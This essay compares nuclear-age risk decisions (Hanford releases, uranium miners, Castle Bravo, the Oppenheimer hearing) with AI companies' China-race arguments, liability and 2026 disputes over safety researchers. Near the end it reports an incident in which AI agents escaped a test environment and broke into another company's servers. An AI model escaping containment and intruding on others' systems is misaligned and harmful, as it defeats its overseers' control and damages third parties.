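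It is hard to judge from public statements how many AI staff hold each of these views, since the people who speak up tend to be either committed or disillusioned. A company that wanted to know could poll its staff with envelopes, as Daniels did, so that no one has to be the first to speak. It could ask employees what chance of catastrophe they think they are taking and what chance they would accept, and it could include the option to stop, which was missing from the Chicago ballot.

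## Firms, indemnities and the people exposed

People who stay on a dangerous project usually share its dangers. Compton would have died with everyone else if the air had caught fire. But a company can keep the income from hazardous work and leave others to pay for the harm. Governments in a hurry have helped companies do this, usually through indemnities, which are promises to pay for the damage.

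Suppose a government offers a firm $20 million to run a plant that has a 1% chance of an accident costing $5 billion. The expected damage is $50 million, so a firm that had to pay for all the damage should refuse. But shareholders do not have to pay a bankrupt firm's remaining debts, so a firm worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion. Its expected loss is $10 million, so it should accept. With a full indemnity the expected loss is zero, and the fee is worth taking even if the chance of an accident is 10%. None of these calculations involves a rival, so outsiders can learn little about a firm's fear of an enemy from its willingness to do dangerous work.

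### One dollar for plutonium

In late 1942 Groves asked the chemical company du Pont to build and run the plants that would make plutonium for the bomb. Its managers doubted the process would work. They also worried about the company's reputation, because a Senate inquiry in the 1930s had attacked it for profiting from the First World War. Groves later recalled telling Walter Carpenter, the company's president, that Germany might soon have such a weapon and that the only known defence was fear of retaliation with the same weapon.

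Du Pont accepted the job and refused to make a profit. The government paid its costs, indemnified it against losses and claims, and added a fee of one dollar. When the company finished before the contract expired, auditors asked for 33 cents back.

The fee rules out profit on the contract as a motive, so du Pont is an unusually clear case of a firm that took on a hazard because of a rival. Patriotism was enough for the company to lend its engineers to the contest with Germany, but not enough for it to risk its own survival without the indemnity.

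Despite its indemnity, du Pont was often more cautious than its customer. Its engineers gave the reactors about a third more fuel channels than the physicists thought necessary, and the extra channels rescued the project when the first large reactor unexpectedly shut down in 1944. The company also proposed a practice evacuation at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State. Groves refused, saying that a drill would cause "a complete breakdown in the security of the project". *What We Now Know*, a chapter of the 1995 report by President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, describes the exchange.

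Congress made such indemnities routine in the late 1950s. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required companies running large nuclear reactors to buy as much private insurance as they could get, then $60 million, and promised up to $500 million of public money on top. Victims of one accident could not claim more than the combined $560 million. That March, a study for the Atomic Energy Commission had estimated that the worst reactor accident could cause $7 billion in property damage, in which case victims might have recovered about 8% of their losses. The Act also protects contractors at government nuclear sites, even when they have been grossly negligent, and Congress has extended it to 2065.

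Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorise extraordinary terms in contracts that help national defence, including contracts outside nuclear work. Officials can use it to indemnify a company against risks they define as unusually hazardous. The protection lapses if the company's senior managers are guilty of wilful misconduct.

These laws have a reasonable defence. No insurer would have fully covered a kind of disaster that had never happened, and a government can nearly always compensate victims when a bankrupt firm cannot. But once a firm no longer bears the loss, somebody else has to enforce safety. Congress partly accepted this in 1988, when it allowed fines for contractors who break nuclear safety rules.

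### Iodine from Hanford

Workers at Hanford dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract plutonium, which released radioactive iodine-131 through the chimney. Iodine collects in the thyroid gland, where iodine-131 can cause cancer. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a simple precaution is to wait before dissolving the fuel. After 90 days, less than a two-thousandth of it is left. From 1944 to 1947, when bombs were urgent and nobody yet understood the hazard well, Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131.

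The AEC took over the Hanford plants from the army in 1947, and its safety advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". The operators let fuel cool for longer and fitted filters, and by 1949 daily releases were a thousandth of their wartime peak. Relations with the Soviet Union worsened throughout those two years, so rivalry with Moscow was compatible with more caution once the engineers had time and better equipment.

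The Soviet test of August 1949 led to one deliberate exception. The Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants and estimate their output from the gases they released, but its instruments could not detect Hanford's cleaner exhaust more than two miles away. So early on 3 December 1949 the operators dissolved "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and still held a quarter of its radioactive iodine, and they switched off the filters that normally caught about 90% of what came out.

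This "Green Run" released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine into the air, and GAO, Congress's audit office, puts the total radioactive release at almost 28,000 curies. The weather was wrong for the experiment, and the plume hung over the area for days. Contamination on nearby plants reached 400 times the level then thought safe for livestock over the long term. Jack Healy, the Hanford scientist who decided to go ahead, recalled no pressure from the Air Force. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk "negligible" but wrote that his safety staff would resist a repeat.

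ACHRE puts the expected harm at 0.04 fatal cancers among 30,000 people, or about a 4% chance of one death. The low figure was partly luck, because nobody at Hanford knew in 1949 that people, especially children, would take in most of the iodine through milk. The benefit is doubtful, since the Green Run does not appear in the Air Force's secret histories of its atomic intelligence work.

### The uranium miners

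The AEC announced in 1948 that it would buy all the uranium ore Americans could mine, at a guaranteed price. Several thousand men, many of them Navajo, went to work in hundreds of mines in Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico. Doctors in Europe had known since 1879 that miners of similar ores died of lung cancer. The cause is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the rock and decays into particles that lodge in the lungs. In 1951 two American scientists worked out the role of those particles, which raised the estimated dose to the lung 76-fold.

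Merril Eisenbud, a safety specialist in the AEC's New York office, recommended in 1948 that the agency write health rules into its contracts with mine operators. The office was already doing this for beryllium, a toxic metal that the bomb programme also needed. According to ACHRE's *The Uranium Miners*, headquarters replied that the law gave the AEC no authority over mines. When the New York office insisted, headquarters moved uranium buying to Washington.

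Researchers from the federal Public Health Service then studied the miners for decades without warning them properly. They needed the owners' permission to enter private mines, and got it by agreeing not to alarm the workers. One of the researchers, Duncan Holaday, later testified that "you knew perfectly well you were not doing the correct thing". The first government pamphlet to mention lung cancer came out in 1959, and the first enforceable federal exposure limit in 1967. By 1990, 410 of the 4,100 miners in the main study had died of lung cancer, when about 75 would have been expected.

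A federal judge who heard the miners' lawsuit in 1983 thought that national security had motivated the government, because it needed a steady supply of uranium and feared that frightened miners would quit. He ruled that the law protected the government from the suit, though he wrote that the men's situation "cries for redress". ACHRE reviewed the records and found no evidence that officials had relied on national security when they decided not to act. Holaday said he had never been told to hold back for security reasons.

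The lack of a written reason is weak evidence, since officials do not always record why they do nothing. The comparison with beryllium is stronger evidence. The AEC bought uranium and beryllium for the same bombs in the same years, yet it protected beryllium workers and not uranium workers. Beryllium made people ill quickly, killed residents near a plant in Ohio and got into the newspapers, and the plant's owner wanted a study because he was worried about his liability. Lung cancer takes ten years or more to appear and is hard to trace to a particular employer. Rivalry with the Soviet Union created the demand for uranium, but it cannot explain why the AEC treated the two groups so differently.

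Cost is a less certain explanation. ACHRE thought that ventilating the mines would have been fairly cheap, but in 1960 a Colorado mining official reportedly said that 98% of mines would have to stop work to meet a proposed limit. Eisenbud had said at a closed AEC meeting in 1956 that the government set the price of ore and could raise it to pay for ventilation. Another official at the meeting reported that the plan was to "sit tight".

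ACHRE's figures allow a rough comparison between the mines and the secret releases:

| Programme | People exposed | Estimated extra cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford's routine iodine releases, 1945–47 | 3,200 | 1.6 |
| Los Alamos tests of bomb parts with radioactive lanthanum, 1944–62 | 10,000 | 0.4 |
| Green Run, 1949 | 30,000 | 0.04 |
| Colorado Plateau uranium mines, to 1990 | 4,100 | About 335 deaths |

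The Green Run was the most directly connected to the Soviet threat and probably did the least harm. Hundreds of men died in the mines, where officials seem not to have invoked the threat. The estimates for the releases are uncertain, but no plausible correction would reverse this ranking of harm.

### Nevada and Bikini

In January 1951, during the Korean War, the United States began testing nuclear bombs in Nevada because the Pacific was far away and expensive to reach. It exploded about a hundred above ground there before 1963. In February 1955 Thomas Murray, a commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission, told his colleagues that nothing must interfere with that spring's tests, while the agency used leaflets to reassure people living downwind. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 1997 that the average American's thyroid had received about two rads from radioactive iodine from the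 Nevada tests, and that children who drank a lot of milk had received far more. A later calculation estimated that this exposure would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers, most of them curable, over the lifetimes of those exposed.

A judge ruled in 1984 that the government had been negligent towards people downwind of the Nevada tests, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because the law shields policy decisions from lawsuits. The uranium miners had lost their case for a similar reason. A contractor with an indemnity can pass its losses to the government, which can then use its immunity to leave the victims uncompensated. Congress offered compensation to both the miners and the people downwind in 1990.

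The worst American nuclear test accident happened on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The Castle Bravo device exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Radioactive coral dust fell on inhabited atolls to the east. Ships and aircraft evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen, and the people of Rongelap, 110 miles away, waited two days to be evacuated. The journal article *Effects of Fallout Radiation on a Human Population* estimated that 64 of them had received a whole-body dose of 175 roentgens, enough to cause radiation sickness. The dust also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died that September.

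Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, told reporters that the wind had shifted unexpectedly. The journal article repeated this, but *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), shows that the forecast was off by only about ten degrees, well within normal error. Kunkle and Ristvet also reject the idea that the explosion's size surprised everyone. Los Alamos had told the test's scientific leaders on 18 February that 15 megatons was possible, and those leaders had planned their own staff's safety around an even higher figure.

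Kunkle, who worked at Los Alamos, and Ristvet, who worked for a defence agency, intended to correct legends that made the planners look foolish, but their findings make some of the planners' choices look worse. They argue that fallout would have reached Rongelap even if the bomb had been as small as expected, because a 7-megaton test later that spring made a cloud of about the same size. The planners knew that explosions on a reef throw up heavier debris than those on a barge in deep water, and partly for that reason they fired four of the six devices in the series from barges. They put Bravo on the reef because that was the only way to use all their measuring instruments. The device was ready on 27 and 28 February, when the winds were somewhat better, but the task force had orders not to fire before 1 March.

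After Bravo succeeded, the scientists in charge did cancel another very large explosion because they no longer needed it, although the device was already assembled.

The "danger area" on the charts existed to keep foreign observers away and hide the size of the explosions, and did not mark where fallout might land. The *Lucky Dragon* was 14 miles outside it and had no warning. Afterwards the navy made the area ten times larger.

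When countries led by India called for a halt to nuclear testing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union by an uncertain margin, and that Moscow could use a halt to catch up and then break the agreement. They treated a lead as a reason to keep testing, whereas the Chicago scientists who petitioned the president in 1945 had thought that a lead obliged a country to show restraint. The Marshall Islanders asked the United Nations to stop the tests or at least require more care. American officials called their suggestions "eminently reasonable" and said that the tests served general peace and security. According to the National Security Archive, Japan received $2 million in 1955, while the islanders harmed by the Bravo test got nothing until the mid-1960s.

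### Keeping quiet for other reasons

The government had good reason to hide some of this from the Soviet Union, which could have disguised its plants if it had learned the purpose of the Green Run. But the records show that officials also kept secrets from Americans for reasons that had little to do with Moscow.

An internal Los Alamos memo of 1946 records that Oppenheimer had asked for all reports on health problems to be classified separately, and its author believed he wanted to protect the project from lawsuits. Two years later the AEC's insurance branch warned that publishing data on changes in workers' blood could have "a shattering effect on the morale of the employees". In the same period the army scattered radioactive tantalum in the Utah desert to test a possible weapon, and a briefing for Truman cited fear of an "adverse public reaction" as a reason for silence. ACHRE found no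 document on the Utah tests that explicitly argued that publicity would help an enemy.

Officials may have thought that public alarm would slow the programme and so help the Soviet Union. By that reasoning, almost any embarrassment would be a matter of national security, and a court or a historian could hardly tell whether officials had acted because of the rivalry or simply to protect themselves.

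### Who sets the limit

These officials decided how much risk other people would take, usually without asking them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies are now making similar decisions. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They argue that the companies have used an alleged arms race with China, together with speculative talk of extinction, to choose their own risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which somebody has to act, and to loosen the safety standards that military systems normally have to meet.

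For contrast, Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to an annual risk of death above about one in ten thousand, roughly the risk of everyday life. He thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave elected governments to decide which to accept. They point out that Starr held this view during a real arms race.

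The comparison makes the nuclear age look better than it was. Starr published his main work on acceptable risk from 1969 onwards, after the Green Run, Bravo and the first two decades of uranium mining, and he was writing about civilian power. The mines had about 335 extra deaths among 4,100 men over some forty years, or roughly two in a thousand each year, which is 20 times the maximum Starr considered acceptable. The United States did develop public standards for nuclear risk, but much of the pressure for them came from people harmed by the earlier secret decisions. Khlaaf and Myers West's main point still holds, since the nuclear history is a good argument for agreeing on limits before accidents happen.

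### The race argument in Sacramento and Washington

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces how AI companies have told lawmakers that safety rules would help China. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook was using the argument by 2018, when he told the Senate that restricting features such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

The first big fight over safety rules for advanced models came in 2024. California's bill SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities before release, and let the state sue if they were careless. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed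 its costs. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* stresses that the bill was narrow, applying only to the largest companies and a small class of models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were, so it is unclear how much the talk of China influenced him. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

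In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. The publication *Transformer* counted more than 30 mentions of China, used to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Some of these proposals would plainly help in a contest with China, but others, such as the one on copyright, would have saved OpenAI a great deal of money even without one.

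The administration published its AI Action Plan in July, with "Winning the Race" on the cover. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraged states from passing their own AI rules and sped up military purchases of AI. It also backed government testing of advanced models for security risks and research into how models work, so the administration did not treat all safety work as a handicap. Congress had considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban made an argument common in Washington, that the country would otherwise lose to China. The House passed the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

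The companies have also put money into elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political action committee that spends money to help or defeat candidates. It raised over $100 million and opposes policies that it says would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two committees of its own. In May 2026 the White House reportedly postponed an order on AI oversight, but the delay alone does not show whether the race argument caused it.

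### The companies' case

The companies have a serious case even if China's government does not want to build superintelligence first, a goal it has not committed itself to. Chinese models are close behind American ones, and Abiri reports that the performance gap shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. California law does not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou, and many Chinese models are free to download. If American rules made American models late or expensive, some customers would switch to models that no American regulator had tested. Fifty different state laws would also burden small companies more than large ones. Lobbyists who make these points may believe them, as du Pont's managers presumably believed Groves about Germany.

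Even a real rival does not justify opposing every rule, because rules differ in the burdens they impose and the harms they prevent. Suppose that mandatory testing cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and that the builders think defeat is half as bad as catastrophe. By the break-even rule, the testing is worth having unless the delay raises the rival's chance of prevailing by more than two percentage points. A company that objects to the testing on national security grounds should be able to explain why a few weeks' delay would make that much difference, but the slogans about SB 1047 included no estimate of this effect.

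Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's law school in Shenzhen, argues that the case for deregulation fails even if security is all that matters. That case assumes that a lead will last, that rules slow companies a lot, and that being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He thinks leads vanish within months because AI spreads quickly, good rules often help companies by removing uncertainty, and deregulation leaves dangerous abilities within reach of enemies and terrorists.

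His first point is persuasive but also counts against his own remedy. If dangerous abilities spread abroad within months, American rules will delay them only briefly unless other countries adopt similar ones. His second point depends heavily on studies of environmental law, which generally find that regulation does little harm to competitiveness. A power station can meet a pollution limit without losing its market to a foreign rival, whereas AI companies fear losing theirs while they comply. Still, the evidence shifts the burden of proof onto people who assume that any safety rule would mean losing the race.

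### Chip controls, for and against

The dispute over chip exports shows that the race argument settles little by itself. Anthropic wants export controls that keep advanced chips from China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. In the summer of 2025 the administration decided to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, which angered many national security experts in Washington, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

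Both sides want the United States to win, but they disagree about what winning means. Selling chips to a rival country is foolish if winning means building superintelligence first, but it makes sense if winning means having the world use American products.

The companies' commercial interests match the two definitions. Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, while Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would gain if they had fewer chips. That does not make either company insincere, and controls also have supporters who sell nothing. Transformer traces the Biden administration's controls partly to officials and research centres with links to Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about global catastrophes. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. So some of the people who did most to bring the race with China into American policy were worried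 about AI's dangers, and companies later cited the same race to argue against safety rules.

### Who would pay for an AI accident

No American law gives AI companies in general an indemnity like du Pont's. A company that sells AI to the military could ask for one under the 1958 law, if officials agreed to call the work unusually hazardous. Otherwise, people harmed by an AI system would have to sue and show that the company had been careless or its product defective. They would also have to trace the harm to a particular model, which may be as hard as tracing a miner's cancer to a particular mine. Contracts often limit what customers can recover. OpenAI's standard terms for individual users have capped claims at a year's payments or $100, whichever is larger.

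In a very large accident, a company's liability would be limited by what it could pay. American regulators value a life saved at more than $10 million, so an accident that killed ten million people would count as a loss of over $100 trillion, close to a year's output for the whole world. No company could pay a significant fraction of that. Bankruptcy would protect the company as an indemnity does, without any contract, but unlike du Pont's indemnity, it would leave the victims with almost nothing. Most of them might live in countries that had no say in the programme, as the people of Rongelap did.

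A government could instead require AI developers to carry insurance, as the Price-Anderson Act did for reactors, and back that insurance with public money only for companies that accept inspection. Companies would then bear part of C again. Insurers would also have to estimate r to set a premium.

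## Secrecy, loyalty and what happened to objectors

If builders don't hear from people who know the technology and think it dangerous, their estimate of r will be too low. A civilisational rivalry narrative can keep those people quiet. If the rival is an enemy of civilisation, officials can take an objection to the programme as help for that enemy and treat the objector as disloyal. If the rival is also trying to steal the technology, the programme's leaders have a good reason for secrecy, which stops outsiders from checking how dangerous the technology is.

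Suppose a project's leaders will accept a 2% chance of catastrophe. Seven of their ten advisers put the chance at 1% and three put it at 10%, so the average is 3.7% and the project should stop. If the three keep quiet, the average falls to 1% and the project goes ahead.

Officials had some grounds for suspicion, since Klaus Fuchs had spied at Los Alamos. Their actions should be judged by whether they punished people for spying and carelessness or for the advice those people gave.

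### The case against Oppenheimer

In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the chief aide to the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Robert Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. One of his grounds was that Oppenheimer had worked to hold back the hydrogen bomb. President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Oppenheimer he could resign as a consultant or face a hearing, and he chose the hearing.

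Kenneth Nichols, the commission's general manager, sent the charges on 23 December. Nearly all concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s, and what he had told security officers about them. The last accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb in 1949 on moral, technical and political grounds, of continuing to oppose it after Truman's order, and of discouraging other scientists from working on it. Nichols wrote that this opposition had "definitely slowed down its development".

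A three-man board under Gordon Gray, a former Secretary of the Army, heard the case in April and May 1954. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, could use FBI files that the defence never saw. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and sent reports of his conversations with his lawyers to Strauss.

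The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. One of its reasons was his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, which it called "disturbing". It said work on the bomb would have started sooner with his enthusiastic support. Its report also held that when scientists advise on matters outside their specialty, officials must be sure the scientists believe the country needs "the strongest possible offensive capabilities in a time of national danger". An adviser who honestly thought a weapon would make the country less safe would fail that test. The dissenter, the chemist Ward Evans, saw no evidence that Oppenheimer had hindered work on the bomb.

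The hydrogen bomb was no longer among the official reasons when Nichols passed the case to the commissioners, who voted four to one against Oppenheimer on 29 June, a day before his contract ran out. The majority cited defects in his character and his associations, and said he had been entitled to his opinion about the weapon.

There is good reason to doubt that his advice played so small a part. The commission had reviewed most of the same associations in 1947, when Strauss was already a member, and had let Oppenheimer keep his clearance. The quarrel over the hydrogen bomb and Strauss's promotion to chairman came later. But Eisenhower had also tightened the security rules in 1953, and Oppenheimer made a damaging admission at the hearing. He said that in 1943 he had invented a story for army security officers about a friend who had approached him on behalf of the Soviets. An official who had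 taken no position on the hydrogen bomb might also have lost his clearance over that.

Fermi and Rabi, who also signed the 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb, called the weapon evil, which was stronger language than Oppenheimer had signed. Yet both kept their clearances, and Rabi succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman. Opposition alone was therefore not enough to ruin an adviser, but it was dangerous for one with a vulnerable past and a powerful opponent. Many American scientists were vulnerable in 1954 because they had left-wing friends they would not have wanted to discuss under oath.

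Teller also suffered for taking the government's side. Many physicists shunned him for years after he testified that he would feel "personally more secure" if public matters rested in other hands.

On 16 December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the 1954 decision against him. She said that the commission had used a flawed process that broke its own regulations, and that later evidence had only confirmed his loyalty.

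### Pauling's numbers

The hearing opened six weeks after the Bravo test scattered radioactive dust over the Marshall Islands, and the public argument soon turned to fallout. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize that year, didn't work for the weapons programme and had no clearance to lose. In 1957 he began collecting signatures from scientists calling for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations more than 9,000 signatures from over 40 countries, and the total later passed 11,000.

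Pauling said about 10,000 people had died or were dying of leukaemia because of the tests. He assumed that radiation does harm in proportion to the dose, however small, so a tiny dose to everyone in the world would still kill some people. Willard Libby, the commissioner who usually spoke for the Atomic Energy Commission on fallout, replied that the average dose was a small fraction of what everyone gets from rocks and cosmic rays. In *Life* magazine, Teller and the physicist Albert Latter compared the danger of worldwide fallout to being an ounce overweight, or to smoking one cigarette every two months.

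Pauling's and Teller's claims conflict less than they seem to, because Pauling was adding up deaths and Teller was describing one person's risk. The world had about 2.8 billion people, so 10,000 deaths would be one person in 280,000, a risk most people would ignore in their own lives. They did disagree about the science, because Teller held that nobody had shown any harm from doses so low.

In an open letter to Albert Schweitzer, the missionary doctor who had also called for an end to testing, Libby asked whether people would accept a very small risk from fallout or prefer to risk annihilation by giving up the weapons on which their freedom and survival depended. His argument is the break-even rule with a small r and an enormous D. But Pauling wanted both sides to stop testing, which would have left the United States with thousands of bombs, so Libby's comparison made Δq look far larger than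 it was.

Other officials went after the objectors. Eisenhower told reporters in June 1957 that some scientists were speaking outside their field and that it looked almost like "an organized affair". The State Department had already refused Pauling a passport in 1952. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee on internal security demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect signatures. He refused because he thought they would suffer reprisals, and the senators backed down from charging him with contempt. Their report still presented him as the leading scientist in Communist peace campaigns.

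The Soviet government did sponsor peace campaigns, and it tended to propose a halt to testing just after finishing a series of its own. That was a fair reason to examine the terms of a test ban, but it had no bearing on how many people would get leukaemia from fallout.

Secrecy protected the official estimate from outside scrutiny much less than it had protected the wartime calculation about igniting the air. Fallout came down everywhere, so scientists without clearances could measure radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth. Radiation regulators later adopted Pauling's assumption that harm is proportional to dose. Using it, federal researchers estimated in the early 2000s that fallout from all atmospheric tests would eventually cause about 11,000 cancer deaths among Americans. That figure cannot confirm Pauling's, because it covers only one country and includes more years and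 more kinds of cancer, but it suggests he was right to estimate deaths in the thousands.

### Refusing missile defence money

In March 1983 President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and two weeks later he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet missiles. Objectors still spoke out, which suggests that a civilisational narrative alone is not enough to silence them.

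In 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois drew up pledges not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative. By the middle of 1986 about 6,500 scientists and engineers had signed, some 3,700 of them professors and senior researchers. The signers included more than half the professors in the country's top twenty physics departments. Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research, told the journal *Science* that he had little interest in funding people who were outspoken against the department's aims. The threat was real, but no signer is known to have lost a job over the pledge.

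The scientists who pledged in the 1980s to refuse Strategic Defense Initiative money could do so openly because they didn't work for the programme. Tenure protected the professors, and most research money in physics came from elsewhere. The signers could make their main argument, that the shield could not work against an enemy trying to defeat it, without secret data. Congress was divided over the programme, and a politician who wanted to call them disloyal would have had to accuse most of the country's leading physicists. The many signers of Linus Pauling's petition against nuclear testing had still come under suspicion in 1960, but by the 1980s the loyalty investigations of the 1950s had a bad reputation.

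Refusing also required little sacrifice from many of the signers, who would never have applied for the money. The pledge is therefore better evidence that objecting was safe than that scientists would make sacrifices to do it. It did not stop the programme, which went on spending billions of dollars a year.

Roy Woodruff ran nuclear weapons design at Livermore, where Teller was promoting a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Woodruff thought that Teller's letters to senior officials, including Paul Nitze, greatly overstated the laser's progress. He wrote corrections, but the laboratory's director would not let him send them. Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985 and ended up in a minor job in an office that colleagues called "Gorky West", after the city to which the Soviet Union had exiled Sakharov. The University of California, which ran the laboratory, later upheld his grievance.

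Woodruff and the signers raised their objections in response to the same president, enemy and missile shield. But he worked for the laboratory he was criticising, and secrecy kept him from making his case publicly. He also questioned whether the weapon worked. Because the laboratory's funding depended on Teller's promises, people could find this unwelcome without thinking him disloyal.

### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

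Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building an AI model, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that neither was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" and thought no other company would be as responsible as theirs. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Rotblat, by contrast, had not been allowed to tell his friends at Los Alamos why he was leaving.

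Coxon's account is better evidence of how colleagues reasoned than of any particular lapse. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but feared it would do so under pressure. He also said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. Mills (2026) adds in *Scoop*, her report of the interview, that he left after four months, two months before his shares vested, so he gave up money to go, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

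Anthropic did not cite a rival to argue against Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible ones. He added that more senior employees were more concerned. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on the blog paddo.dev, quotes Dario Amodei telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

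In this case, the objector brought up the rivals, as the company's reason for carrying on. That is evidence for the replacement argument and for competitive pressure, and against the idea that builders who believe in a race must treat a critic as a traitor.

The government's reaction fits that idea better. On 14 September, six days after the resignation and two days after Amodei called for AI development to slow down, President Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) adds that he called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". He did not name Coxon, but he named Amodei, even though Amodei's company has campaigned to keep advanced chips out of China.

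David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Eisenhower had said nearly the same of Pauling's signers. There was some planning, since according to paddo the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared. But people who resign in protest often talk to a newspaper first, and that does not make their warnings false. According to *I am the Hoax Buster*, an Axios article (Basu, 2026), Sacks and his podcast co-hosts went further and called the wave of warnings a "psyop" tied to the election season.

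Some of this language predates the episode. In a column titled *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026), a board member of a political committee that campaigns for AI rules, writes that Marc Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* called people who ask for safety and responsibility "enemies" of civilisation. This is an overstatement, because Andreessen wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, though he did describe preventing AI that could have saved lives as a form of murder.

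The accusations have not silenced the industry so far. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, the weekend before Trump's posts, that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Trump's posts carried no legal penalty, whereas the officials of 1954 could end an adviser's access to the whole field with one vote. The posts' effect on employees who have never spoken up, or on people who need a government contract, is harder to tell.

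### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Journal's sources said the information had gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

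The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company responded on 9 October. Kelvin Chan of the Associated Press reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni said the three were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

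Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

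The cause is still unknown outside the company, and OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared or which rule each of them broke. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who embarrass it.

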